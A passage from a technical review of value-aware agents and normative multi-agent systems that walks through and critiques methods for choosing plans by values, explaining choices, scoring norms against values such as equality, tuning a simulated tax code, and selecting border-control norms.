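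Cranefield and colleagues adapted their labels from a system that uses preferences instead of values. *Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems* (Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that books holidays. Its user can state preferences such as "I prefer to fly rather than travel by train", or make one choice depend on another, such as flying with a certain airline if the hotel has five stars. The agent tries to satisfy these preferences but will still book a holiday if it can't.

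The programmer labels the lowest-level plans with their properties and costs, and the system passes this information up to the goals above them. For example, if the cheapest bed costs $100 and the cheapest transport $90, a holiday costs at least $190. It could cost as much as $1,055 if the agent tries every option and gets no refunds for failed bookings. The user sees only this summary and doesn't need to know how the plans work.

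Preferences also affect the order of tasks. If the user wants to take the train and spend the savings on a better room, the agent has to book the train first. Visser and colleagues implemented the method in Jadex, a platform for BDI agents, and demonstrated it on the holiday agent. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) expresses preferences as "all else being equal" statements and lets the agent reason about them with the same mechanism it uses for beliefs, which leaves the rest of the agent largely unchanged.

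In both systems, an agent's preference for one airline doesn't help it choose a dinner. Its values can guide choices in different tasks, but only because the programmer has worked out in advance how each plan affects them.

### Explaining a choice

An agent that chooses plans this way keeps a record that can be used to explain its actions. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues built a program that turns this record into an explanation. They drew on Bertram Malle's research into how people explain behaviour, which identifies three kinds of reason: beliefs, desires and "valuings", meaning positive or negative attitudes towards an action or its outcome.

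In one example, Jo is visiting a university and wants coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee and requires a staff card. Ann has good coffee in her office, but Jo can only get it when she is there. The shop has the best coffee but charges for it. Suppose an agent in Jo's place goes to the shop. To explain this choice, the program looks through the agent's options and the actions it took. It collects the condition that made the shop possible (the agent had money), the conditions that ruled out other options (Ann was out), and the preference that decided between the remaining options (the shop's coffee is better than the kitchen's). It can also add the goal the action served, any later step it prepared for, and any option the agent had tried without success.

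Winikoff and colleagues tested which explanations people prefer. In the first study, 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, read about the coffee scenario and one of three observed choices. Each person then ranked five explanations. The two highest-ranked explanations were one that combined valuings with beliefs, such as "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money", and one that compared the chosen coffee with the alternatives. In two of the three groups, people preferred the combination to the comparison alone.

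The second study, about a software personal assistant, recruited participants through university lectures, email and social media. They preferred explanations that included beliefs, desires and valuings, and including valuings was most strongly linked to a high ranking. Mentioning that one step prepared for another did not help.

Both studies measured which explanations people preferred, not whether the explanations helped them predict the agent or notice its mistakes. The explanations come from the same options and preferences that produced the behaviour, so they aren't justifications made up afterwards. But if a programmer wrongly labels the office coffee as bad, the agent will avoid it and the explanation will repeat the error.

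### Other people's values

The robot and the holiday agent each serve one user, but many decisions affect other people too. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents personal agents that take everyone affected into account. One example is Gimli, a phone app that shares its user's location with friends and family. Frank, a student, has promised his mother Grace that she will know where he is when he's away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who forbids him to reveal Harold's location publicly. Frank enjoys the attention he gets from sharing his location publicly, but doing so now would also reveal Harold's.

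For each action, the agent estimates how far it promotes each value, taking into account whether it complies with the applicable norms and what sanctions might follow. The agent then measures how far the action falls short of the best available one for that value, scales this loss from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by the value's weight. Each action gets two scores, the sum of its weighted losses and the largest of them. A parameter, k, determines how much each score counts, and the agent normally picks the action with the lowest combined score. If several actions are nearly tied for the lowest score, it may choose any of them.

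Ajmeri and colleagues give Harold's privacy a weight of 4 and his other values 1 each. Frank's pleasure and recognition get 2 each, and his privacy and security get 1 each. When the two scores count equally, the best action is to share the location only with Grace, which also keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's prohibition.

A simplified version that counts only Frank's pleasure and recognition and Harold's privacy shows why the second score matters. Suppose a public post is best for Frank and worst for Harold, and telling only Grace is the reverse. Both options have a total loss of 4. The largest single loss is 4 for the public post but only 2 for telling Grace, so the agent tells Grace.

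Ajmeri and colleagues connect this score to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a fair society improves the position of its worst-off members. But in the simplified example, Frank loses as much in total from telling only Grace as Harold would lose from a public post, though Frank's loss is split across two values. The published formula compares losses on single values rather than each person's total loss, so it protects someone with one strong concern more than someone with several moderate ones.

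To test the design, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students (81% of them men) about their privacy attitudes, the values they preferred and how they would share their location in different situations. They used the answers to generate simulated societies that were cautious, conscientious or casual about privacy. Compared with baseline agents, Elessar agents improved both the average experience and the worst experience of any user, and the results held for societies of different sizes and degrees of connection. Nobody used the agents, so the study can't show whether they would satisfy real users.

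### Values and norms together

Elessar turns norms into effects on values, so an agent can break a norm when the values at stake outweigh it. Other researchers model norms and values as separate influences on behaviour. *No smoking here* (Dechesne, Di Tosto and colleagues, 2013) uses two simulations of a smoking ban to study how a society's values relate to whether people accept and obey a new norm.

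*The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) uses such a model to simulate the ultimatum game, in which a player can refuse the split on offer, and compares the results with data from people. Agents with both values and norms produced overall behaviour within the 95% confidence interval for human behaviour more often than the other models tested. Values accounted for the stable part of an agent's behaviour and norms for the part that changed. This is some evidence for modelling both, though matching the behaviour of a group doesn't prove that individual players reason this way.

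### What someone has to write down

The meal scenario needs effect labels on twelve plans, and a small change to one label can change which plan wins. With the alternative levels under which local pizza wins, raising the frozen meal's effect on desire from 10 to 12 would lower its total from 6,225 to 5,949 and make it the winner. It would be hard to justify 12 rather than 10. Someone also has to set the targets and saliences, unless the agent can learn them from the user's behaviour.

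Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, in *Simulations with Values*, note that there was no widely applicable method for translating abstract values into concrete ones and linking them to choices, and propose a framework for doing so. Nunes and Luck, in *Softgoal-based Plan Selection in Model-driven BDI Agents*, similarly note that techniques for selecting plans need a lot of customising for each application.

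Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, instead define values through properties that a computer can check. In uHelp, an app for finding help within one's social network, a community of single mothers understood fairness as not asking for more help than you offer. A community supporting older people rejected that definition because the older people mostly needed help and rarely volunteered. This second community wanted the work shared evenly among the helpers. A program can check either property in the app's records, so nobody has to guess a number for each plan's effect on fairness. An agent choosing a fair plan still has to predict the plan's results.

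The explanations also depend on access to the agent's goals, plans and actions. A company can provide this access for its own robot, but the host of an online market would usually have to rely on explanations from the owners of the programs that trade there.

Language models could reduce the work of writing plans and labels. If a model only proposes the labels, people can check them before the agent runs, and the agent still chooses by a calculation that anyone can repeat, which is lost if the model chooses the plan itself. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) provides a vocabulary for recording which belief motivated a desire and which intention fulfils it. Such a record could show that the robot served pizza because it believed the user was hungry. Toast would also have fed the user, so the record would still need the reason for choosing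 pizza. The model could give a reason, but nothing in the cycle guarantees that it describes how the model chose.

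## How is a norm scored against a value?

To choose between two rules, the operator of an online market needs a score for how well each one serves a value such as equality. Sierra and colleagues proposed a formula for this score, and several later models build on it.

### Averaging over paths

In their model, a preference function compares two states of the world from one person's point of view and with respect to one value. It returns a number from −1 to 1 that is positive if the person prefers the second state, negative if they prefer the first and 0 if they are indifferent.

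A path is a sequence of steps in which each step starts from the state where the previous one ended. To score a norm, one follows the paths that are possible under it, works out at each step how much the person prefers the new state to the old one, and takes the average:

alignment = sum of the preferences over all steps ÷ total number of steps

A positive score means the norm tends to move the society towards states the person prefers. Subtracting one norm's score from another's gives their relative alignment. Listing every path soon becomes impractical, because two players who each choose between two actions can play ten rounds in more than a million ways. Sierra and colleagues therefore sample paths of a fixed length at random.

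Every step counts equally, as if all steps were equally likely. Sierra and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and suggest giving less weight to unlikely paths when the probabilities are known. One could also give more weight to the distant future, or prefer steady improvement to a score that swings up and down.

### A taxed prisoner's dilemma

They try the formula on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players, α and β, each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always pays a player more, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Sierra and colleagues compare three norms: no tax, a tax of one third on every gain, and an "incremental" tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. After tax, α and β receive:

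| Round | No tax | One-third tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Both defect | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 |

The state of the world is the wealth, x and y, that the players have accumulated so far. The simplest of the paper's measures of equality takes the gap between them as a share of the richer player's wealth:

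inequality = |x − y| ÷ max(x, y)

The preference for a step is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it.

Suppose both players cooperate in one round and α exploits β in the next. With no tax, the second round takes their wealth from 6 each to 15 and 6. Inequality rises from 0 to 9/15, so the round scores −0.60. With the one-third tax, wealth goes from 4 each to 10 and 4, and the score is −6/10, again −0.60. With the incremental tax, wealth goes from 3 each to 7 and 3, and the score is −4/7, or about −0.57.

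The one-third tax shrinks the gap and the richer player's wealth by the same fraction, so their ratio stays the same. The incremental tax takes 5/9 of an exploiter's gain but only half of a cooperator's, so it narrows the gap a little.

Under this measure, the steps also cancel. The inequality after one round is the inequality before the next, so it enters the sum once with each sign, leaving only the inequality at the start and at the end. If β takes revenge in the third round of the untaxed game, both players have 15 and the total returns to 0, the same as if they had cooperated throughout. When players start out equal, therefore, no norm can score above 0. Over ten rounds, scores range from −0.1 to 0, so a score means little except in comparison with others.

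The incremental tax scores best, but it leaves two cooperators with 3 each, the same as if both had defected, so real players might well stop cooperating. The simulation can't show this because Sierra and colleagues deliberately leave strategy aside and have the players choose at random, whatever the tax is.

### Four readings of equality

People mean different things by equality, so the paper gives four formulas that α might use. Three of them involve a player's growth, which is the fraction of their wealth after a step that they gained in that step. When α exploits β in the untaxed game above, α's growth is 9/15 = 0.6 and β's is 0.

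If α simply prefers equal wealth, the step scores −0.60, as before. Sierra and colleagues describe a second reading, in which α prefers equality only if its own gain is not lower. They compute it as (1 − new inequality) × α's growth, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A third reading, meant to favour personal gain only if equality is not lower, is half of α's growth minus half of β's, which gives 0.30. The last reading counts only α's growth, which gives 0.60.

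The two compromise formulas do not quite match their descriptions. Both give the step a positive score even though it turned perfect equality into a large gap. One formula uses the level of equality after the step and ignores how far it fell, and the other only checks whether α is growing faster than β.

Sierra and colleagues then simulated 20,000 games of ten rounds for each combination of reading and behaviour. In the results below, one player always makes the same choice and the other chooses at random. "Incremental" means that the incremental tax came first and the other two norms tied.

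| α's reading of equality | α always cooperates | α always defects | β always cooperates | β always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | Incremental | Incremental | Incremental | Incremental |
| Equality without personal loss | Tie | Tie | Tie | Incremental |
| Gain without loss of equality | Tie | Tie | Tie | Incremental |
| Personal gain | No tax, then one-third, then incremental | Misprinted in the paper | Tie | No tax and incremental tie, ahead of one-third |

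Someone who cares about equal wealth always gets the same answer. Under the two compromise readings, the norms differ only when β always defects and so never ends up poorer than α. A purely selfish α who always cooperates ranks the taxes by how much of a gain of 6 each one leaves.

That last ranking is odd, because none of the four formulas gives a different result when all wealth shrinks by the same fraction. If both players start with nothing, the one-third tax should tie with no tax in every cell, but in the bottom row it sometimes ranks lower. A small starting sum would explain this, though the paper doesn't mention one.

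When both players chose at random in the simulation, all three norms tied under every reading. Sierra and colleagues explain that random play leads to an egalitarian society, which none of the norms makes less equal. But the equal-wealth formula gives different results for the norms. For players who start with nothing, average final inequality is about 0.28 with no tax and about 0.23 with the incremental tax. The difference is smaller for an α who always cooperates (0.59 against 0.56), yet the paper reports a clear win for the incremental tax in that case. It gives no threshold for a tie.

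### Scoring only the outcome

Montes and Sierra use a function that grades a single state from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it), instead of comparing pairs of states. They score a normative system by averaging the grade of the final state over many simulated runs.

Equality is scored as 1 − 2 × the Gini index, so perfect equality scores 1 and extreme inequality scores roughly −1. Fairness is scored as 2 × the share of tax evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, minus 1. If seven of ten evaders end up there, fairness is 0.4.

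A norm can score 0 and still have had an effect. Montes and Sierra also calculated the scores with no taxes or fines, so that everyone kept their initial wealth, and got 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness. These scores follow almost entirely from the set-up, because wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about 1/3, and by chance about a fifth of the evaders start in the poorest fifth. Norms that score 0.34 on equality have therefore not improved it, and norms that score 0 on fairness have raised it by 0.59.

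The scale also depends on the number of agents. With two agents, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.5 even if one of them owns everything, so the equality score can't be negative. In the prisoner's dilemma, this grounding gives the state where the agents hold 15 and 6 a score of 0.57, although the step that led there scored −0.60 on the other measure.

Whether one grades the path or the outcome makes little difference for the equal-wealth measure, because the intermediate values cancel when the steps are added. It matters more for personal gain. If α exploits β twice in a row and goes from 6 to 15 to 24, the steps score 0.60 and 0.375, or 0.975 in total, while a single step from 6 to 24 scores 0.75. Grading only the end makes the score independent of how the gain is divided into steps, but then a society that was miserable until the last round can score as well as one that was comfortable throughout.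 Montes and Sierra mention averaging over all the states visited, or taking the worst of them, as alternatives.

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, keep the path-based score but average within each path first and then across paths, so a step on a short path counts for more than a step on a long one. Their example is a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays safe and the norm scores 0 on safety. Under "drive fast when safe", the car can go from safe to unsafe (−0.2) and then to an accident (−0.4), and the norm scores about −0.22 over four possible paths.

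Barez and Torr list the probabilities of the car's moves, such as 0.6 for an accident when it drives fast in an unsafe state, but their formula treats all paths as equally likely, so an accident that happened once in a million trips would count as much as an ordinary trip. They acknowledge that their formal model assumes each action has one certain result, and that nobody has yet tested the method empirically.

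### Outcomes or declarations

All of these scores rest on a consequentialist view, in which a norm promotes a value only if its outcomes do. Alternatively, a designer can declare how far each norm promotes each value. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, take these degrees and the society's ranking of its values as given, and use them to choose between candidate norms. Montes and Sierra call this approach implicitly deontological, meaning that a norm's support for a value belongs to the norm itself and does not depend on its outcomes. They put Elessar's personal agents in the same category.

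They object that the declared numbers come without justification. This matters because the one-third tax on every gain leaves the equal-wealth score unchanged in the prisoner's dilemma, though many people would declare that it promotes equality.

Declarations have advantages too. They need no simulation, whereas the accuracy of an outcome score depends on the model of how agents behave. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to change with the agents' reasoning and the mix of agents in the society. Declarations also suit values that concern conduct. In Sierra and colleagues' model, a preference compares two states and ignores the action that connects them. If an honest seller and a lying seller make the same sale at the same price, both reach the same state, and a ban on lying doesn't change the score unless the state records the lie.

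### Values as trees of properties

Osman and d'Inverno propose a way to avoid this restriction. They arrange checkable properties, like those for fairness in uHelp, in a taxonomy that branches from an abstract concept to more specific ones and ends in the properties. For uHelp, "fairness" branches into concepts such as "balanced give and take" and "balanced division of labour". A property can describe an outcome, such as an even distribution of tasks, or apply to an action, as in a rule that lying is never acceptable.

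Each concept and property has an importance from −1 to 1, with negative numbers meaning opposition. A parent's importance is the average of its children's. Several communities can use the same taxonomy because each sets its own importances. In Osman and d'Inverno's illustration, the community supporting older people gives an even division of work an importance of 0.9 and sets the give-and-take properties to 0. The single mothers then adopt the new property alongside their own, with importances of 0.7 and 0.8.

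Scoring a community's behaviour means multiplying how far it satisfies each property by that property's importance, adding the results and dividing by the number of properties. Suppose give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, and the division of work has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment with fairness is then (0.5 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.475.

That score is better than it looks because one of the two properties has an importance of 0.5, which limits the maximum to 0.75. Adding a third property with an importance of 0.1 would lower the score to 0.35 even if the community satisfied it completely. Dividing by the sum of the importances instead would avoid both problems and give 0.63 for the original example.

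The published definition of give and take also seems to be the wrong way round. It requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and the satisfaction formula rises with that ratio, so a community scores as fairer the more its members ask for help relative to how much they offer. Such a mistake would be much harder to find if a programmer had assigned each norm a number for fairness instead of writing out the property.

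### Choosing the formula

Someone still has to decide which property represents the value. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, points out that economists have many formulas for income inequality alone, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. These formulas can give different results. For example, the Palma ratio divides the income of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%, so moving money between two households in the middle 50% can change the Gini index but not the Palma ratio.

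Osman argues that the people concerned should determine the formula. In a project with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, she and her colleagues are collecting patient cases, each recording the patient's condition, an action and the change that followed. Doctors mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. An algorithm will then search for the formulas that best reproduce the doctors' judgements.

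Other researchers learn the grounding from comparisons, since people often find it easier to say which of two things is fairer than to say how fair each one is. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) assumes that each value has an underlying alignment function, which people can't state but reveal through such comparisons. The grounding is the set of these functions, and a person's value system is a ranking based on them.

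*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to sequences of actions, such as a road trip. It assumes that a trip's alignment with a value is the sum of a reward for each stretch of road, and that a person's overall preference is a weighted sum of the trip's alignments with each value, with no negative weights. Because each reward depends on the state and the action taken there, two actions that lead to the same state can now score differently. The equal-wealth measure also fits the assumption, since the changes at each step add up to the change over the whole game. But a sum over stretches of road generally can't reproduce the judgement of someone who rates a trip's safety by its most dangerous moment.

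## How are norms chosen to fit a society's values?

Once norms have scores, a designer can search for the ones that score best, by tuning or by selection. In tuning, the designer fixes the form of the rules, such as "each wealth group pays a share of its wealth in tax", and a program looks for the best numbers to put in them. In selection, the designer lists finished rules, and a program picks the subset that best fits the society's values. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) describes the two approaches as somewhat opposite.

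### Tuning a tax code

The tax simulation has four norms, which depend on 12 numbers. The tax and redistribution norms each have one number for each fifth of the population by wealth, and the detection and fine norms have one each. The chance of catching an evader can't go above 50%, because enforcement is hard.

A code's score comes from running the simulation, so no formula shows which way to adjust each number. Montes and Sierra therefore use a genetic algorithm, which combines good solutions to make new ones. It starts with 100 random tax codes and scores each one by averaging 500 simulated runs of ten rounds. To choose a parent, it draws two codes at random and keeps the better one. It then blends the numbers of two parents to make new codes, and it carries the five best old codes into the next generation. The search stops when a code scores above 0.9, when 50 generations pass without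 an improvement, or after 500 generations. A search that ran for all 500 generations would need 25 million simulated runs.

Montes and Sierra ran this search with four targets. The first two were equality alone and fairness alone. The third was the product of the two scores, corrected so that two negative scores don't make a positive one. The fourth was the lower of the two average scores.

| Tax code | Equality | Fairness | Product |
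|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes or fines | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Tuned for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Tuned for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Tuned for the product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Tuned for the lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

An equality score of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025, and a fairness score of 0.93 means that about 96% of evaders end up in the poorest fifth. Montes and Sierra call these codes optimal, but the search stops as soon as a code scores above 0.9, so better ones may exist.

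The equality code taxes every group at between 20% and 35% and returns the money in roughly equal shares. The fairness code taxes the two richest groups, where undetected evaders tend to end up, at 72% and 66%, and gives the largest share of the fund, 42%, to the middle group. The poorest group is taxed at 1% and receives 2% of the fund, so agents who fall into it tend to stay there. That group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are stuck in it too, which the fairness score does not take into account.

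### Serving several values at once

Montes and Sierra say that values are compatible to degree d under a normative system if the system scores at least d on each value. The degree of compatibility is therefore the lowest score in each row, which is −0.28 for the equality code, 0.60 for the fairness code, and 0.71 and 0.74 for the last two.

They conclude that equality and fairness are very incompatible under the equality code, but that code improved both. Fairness rose from −0.59 to −0.28, as the share of evaders who ended up in the poorest fifth grew from about 20% to about 36%. The product of the two scores still fell, from −0.22 to −0.26, because raising one score lowers the product when the other is negative. A search guided by the product can therefore reject a change that improves both values.

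The last two codes in the table offer a choice between more fairness and more equality. Under the product code, 94% of evaders are in the poorest fifth and the Gini index is about 0.15. Under the other, 87% are in the poorest fifth and the index is 0.13. The second code also splits the population into a richer and a poorer group, with all the evaders in the poorer one. Its fine of 85% is the highest of the four, but it scores lower on fairness than the product code, whose fine is 77%. Montes and Sierra take this as more evidence that detection and fines alone don't push evaders to the bottom.

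None of the four tuned codes beats another on both values. A set of solutions like this, in which improving one value means giving up some of another, is called a Pareto front. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) search for the whole front instead of first merging the values into one score. They use the same tax model but give different values to different parties. The government wants equality, and the middle group wants fairness. The richest group wants as much of the total wealth as possible, the next richest wants to gain as much as possible from the fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. The second-poorest group has no value of its own, so its results show how the other parties' values affect it.

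The poorest group's value is scored as 1 minus the group's tax rate, so the score depends only on the wording of the rule. The fairness code above would score 0.99 on this value while returning almost nothing to the group.

Riad and colleagues tried four search algorithms and report that the choice affects the solution. The values shape which codes are on the front, and the agents then vote to choose one. Each agent has random weights on the norms, with most of the weight on a favourite, and votes for the code with the highest weighted total. An agent whose favourite norm is the fine will therefore vote for a code with high fines, even if another code serves its group's value better.

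### Which norm deserves the credit?

A designer may also want to know how much each of the four norms contributes to the improvement in the score. Montes and Sierra calculate this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. They treat the norms as the team and the improvement as the winnings.

To remove a norm, they reset it to a baseline that leaves everyone's wealth unchanged: no tax, equal shares of the fund, no detection and no fine. They then add the norms back one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in the score. Because the change may depend on which norms are already in place, they average it over all 24 possible orders. The credits add up to the improvement over the baseline.

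| Norm | Equality code | Fairness code | Product code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |

The last column should add up to 0.66 + 0.22 = 0.88, as in the paper's appendix, but the published credits add up to only 0.83. The product code's real score may be closer to 0.61, which would give the right sum. Multiplying its separate scores for equality and fairness, 0.71 and 0.88, gives about 0.62.

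The equality code has to narrow the wealth gap mostly by handing the tax money back in equal shares, because a tax that takes the same fraction from everyone leaves the Gini index unchanged, and the rates in this code are fairly close to one another. If everyone paid 27% and got an equal share of the fund, each round would multiply the index by 0.73/1.0135, or about 0.72. Over ten rounds, it would fall from 0.33 to about 0.01, giving an equality score of about 0.97. Montes and Sierra instead think the code narrows the gap when it collects taxes, since the tax norm gets nearly all the credit and redistribution almost none.

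Redistribution gets little credit because "removing" the norm means replacing it with its baseline, an equal split, and this changes almost nothing. The credit would be divided differently if the baseline returned to each group what it had paid in. Montes and Sierra set this baseline by intuition and have no general method for finding one.

A credit of zero proves that a norm is irrelevant only if adding a norm never lowers the score. Montes and Sierra tested this condition for three of the codes, and it held only for the equality code. The tax rates get 0.00 in the product code, but they may raise the score in some orders and lower it in others.

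### Selecting from a list of proposals

Tuning suits a designer who already knows what kind of rules to use. A legislature often has many separate proposals, some of which contradict or repeat others. Serramia and colleagues designed their 2018 method for this situation.

The follow-up, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, uses an airport border as its example, with seven candidate norms:

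1. Everyone may cross freely.
2. Everyone must show an identity card.
3. Everyone must show a passport.
4. Everyone must pass a security check.
5. Everyone must fill in a customs form.
6. Foreigners must fill in a customs form.
7. Locals must fill in a customs form.

Norm 1 promotes free movement and is incompatible with all the others, which promote safety. Norms 2 and 3 are substitutes, so one is enough. Norm 5 is more general than norms 6 and 7, so choosing it along with either would be redundant, and choosing 6 and 7 together would amount to choosing 5. A sound norm system is a selection with no such conflicts or redundancies.

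The 2018 method scores norms using the ranking of values and each norm's declared support for them, which ranges from −1 to 1. Each value's worth is the total worth of the values immediately below it in the ranking, plus a small amount. A norm's value score is the sum of its support for each value times that value's worth, and a norm system's value score is the sum of its norms' scores. The designer can combine this score with the aims of representing as many proposals as possible and keeping costs low within a budget.

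A linear program then finds the best sound system. It has one yes-or-no variable for each norm, and constraints such as "at most one of norms 2 and 3". The problem is NP-hard, but on randomly generated test problems, standard software usually took about 7 seconds for 1,000 norms. With 5,000 norms, the median time was 199 seconds without values and 227 seconds with values assigned at random.

Serramia and colleagues suggest applying the method to *Parlement et Citoyens*, a website where French citizens help draft laws. By November 2017, it had completed 11 consultations and collected 1,411 proposed articles. The solver could easily handle that many, but someone would have to identify which proposals conflict, overlap or replace one another. If all the articles belonged to one problem, someone would have to check about 995,000 pairs. Serramia and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of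 these relations to future work.

### Adding up values or ranking them

The 2020 paper argues that the earlier method, which adds up the scores of norms, can choose the wrong ones. Suppose a society ranks free movement above safety, so that safety is worth 1 and free movement 2. A norm allowing free border crossing scores 2. Norms requiring a passport, a security check and a customs form score 1 each, or 3 together. The method therefore picks the three safety norms, although the society cares more about free movement.

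The same thing can happen with more values. Suppose three values are worth 4, 2 and 1. Norm A serves the top value and is incompatible with norms B, C and D. B and C each serve the middle value, and D serves the lowest. A scores 4, but B, C and D together score 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the additive method picks them.

The 2020 method avoids this by using only the ranking. It sorts the norms into classes according to the values they promote, then counts how many norms from each class a system contains, starting with the highest class. A alone has the counts (1, 0, 0), and B, C and D together have (0, 2, 1). The method compares these counts in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words, so the first difference decides and it picks A.

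Choosing A means giving up two norms that serve the middle value and one that serves the lowest. The method would choose A even if that meant giving up 200 norms like B and 100 like D. Value-based argumentation has the same problem.

Both methods use numeric weights. Serramia and colleagues turn the ranking back into numbers so that a linear program can use it. Each norm in the lowest class gets a weight of 1, and each norm in a higher class gets 1 plus the total weight of all the norms in the classes below. D gets 1, B and C get 1 + 1 = 2 each, and A gets 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so A now outweighs the other three combined, 6 to 5. The 2018 method failed on the border example because its weights did not depend on how many norms served each value.

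These weights depend on which norms are on the list. Adding one more norm like D would raise A's weight from 6 to 9. With ten classes of 100 norms each, the highest weight would be about 10^18, too large for the usual number format in such software to represent exactly.

The border example also depends on leaving out the harm that norms do to values. The 2020 method counts only the values that norms promote and leaves demotion to future work. In the 2018 paper, however, free crossing fully demotes safety and the checks fully demote free movement. If demotion counted, with free movement worth 2 and safety worth 1, free crossing would score 2 − 1 = 1 and each check 1 − 2 = −1, so the additive method would pick free crossing too. (In the 2018 paper's slightly different version of the example, the solver adds a customs form to free crossing, although by the paper's formula this lowers the total.)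 Counting harm would not help with norms A to D if A were incompatible with the others for a reason other than harm and none of them demoted the top value.

A problem with the lexicographic method is that it can reject many norms for a small benefit to the least important value. It puts a norm that serves both the top and the lowest value in a higher class than norms that serve only the top value. If that norm is incompatible with ten norms from the lower class, the method prefers it to all ten.

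When safety ranks above free movement, Serramia and colleagues report two equally good solutions. Both include a security check and a customs form for everyone, and they differ only in whether they use the identity card or the passport. But their definitions also allow a form for foreigners only or for locals only. Each counts as one safety norm, just like the form for everyone, so six solutions are tied. The method favors the rule that treats everyone alike only if equal treatment is one of the ranked values. The 2018 method could break the tie if the designer gave general norms a higher score for the proposals they represent.

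The number of candidate norms also affects the choice. If free movement and safety are equally important, the 2020 method still chooses the three safety norms, because it treats a larger selection as better. Someone who wanted stricter borders could split the security check into a bag search and a body scan, which would make the method rank the safety option even higher.

### What perfect compliance assumes

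The agents in the tax simulation never change their behaviour, so no fine deters evaders and no tax rate makes honest agents start cheating.

Suppose agents only want to lose as little as possible in each round, and the fine is a share of the agent's wealth, which seems to be the paper's definition. An agent who pays loses the tax. An agent who evades loses the tax plus the fine if caught, up to their entire wealth, and otherwise loses nothing. Under the equality code, the richest group pays 27% in tax, while evading costs 0.44 × (0.27 + 0.61), or about 39% on average, so paying is better. No other group gains by evading under this code either.

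The other codes deter evasion less well. Under the product code, the second-poorest group pays 79%, but evaders are caught only 31% of the time, so they lose at most 31% on average. Evasion is cheaper than paying for four of the five groups under this code, for three under the code tuned for the lower score, and for two under the fairness code. Since the chance of detection can't exceed 50%, any tax above 50% makes evasion worthwhile, whatever the fine. If the fine is instead a share of the unpaid tax, evading never costs more than paying, even with detection and fines at their maximum. The codes that did best on both values would therefore give most honest agents a reason to stop paying.

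Montes and Sierra say that their method also works with agents who decide for themselves whether to obey. The search would then have to simulate those decisions, and a code with a 79% tax would probably score much lower. Simulating policy for real governments would require a realistic model of how people respond to taxes. Montes and Sierra describe their tax model as a toy and leave real policy design to future work.

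Perfect compliance is more realistic in an online institution, such as an auction site, because software can regiment its norms. Montes and Sierra point out that regimentation is rare in everyday life but often technically possible in virtual environments. However, the software controls only what happens on the site, so a seller can still agree a price with a buyer by phone or open a second account.

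Online institutions are also often open, so their members come and go. Both tuning and selection happen before the norms take effect, and tuning relies on a simulated population that may stop resembling the real one. Some systems instead revise their norms while running, as Montes and Sierra explain in their 2021 paper. The agents may agree on new norms among themselves, or a "norm engine" may detect conflicts and change the norms in response. An engine that monitored a value such as equality could alert the operator when a tuned code had stopped working, if the site recorded the data needed to measure that value.

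Norm selection also assumes compliance, so a passport rule gets the same credit for safety whether or not travellers obey it. The 2018 method lets a designer include enforcement expenses in a norm's cost, but spending more on enforcement doesn't raise the norm's value score.

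## How are the values of many people combined?

The methods that choose norms for a society take its ranking of values as given. But members of a real society disagree about how much each value matters and about what acting on it requires in a particular case, so the society has no single ranking until somebody works one out from their views.

### Importance and interpretation

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) models a person's value system by how important each value is to them and how they interpret it. It illustrates differing interpretations with funeral dress, where wearing black shows respect in Western cultures, while Asian cultures favour white.

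One part of the model is a table of interpretations, which rates each action from −1 to 1 on each value. The other compares the values in pairs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. For example, someone may prefer environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75.

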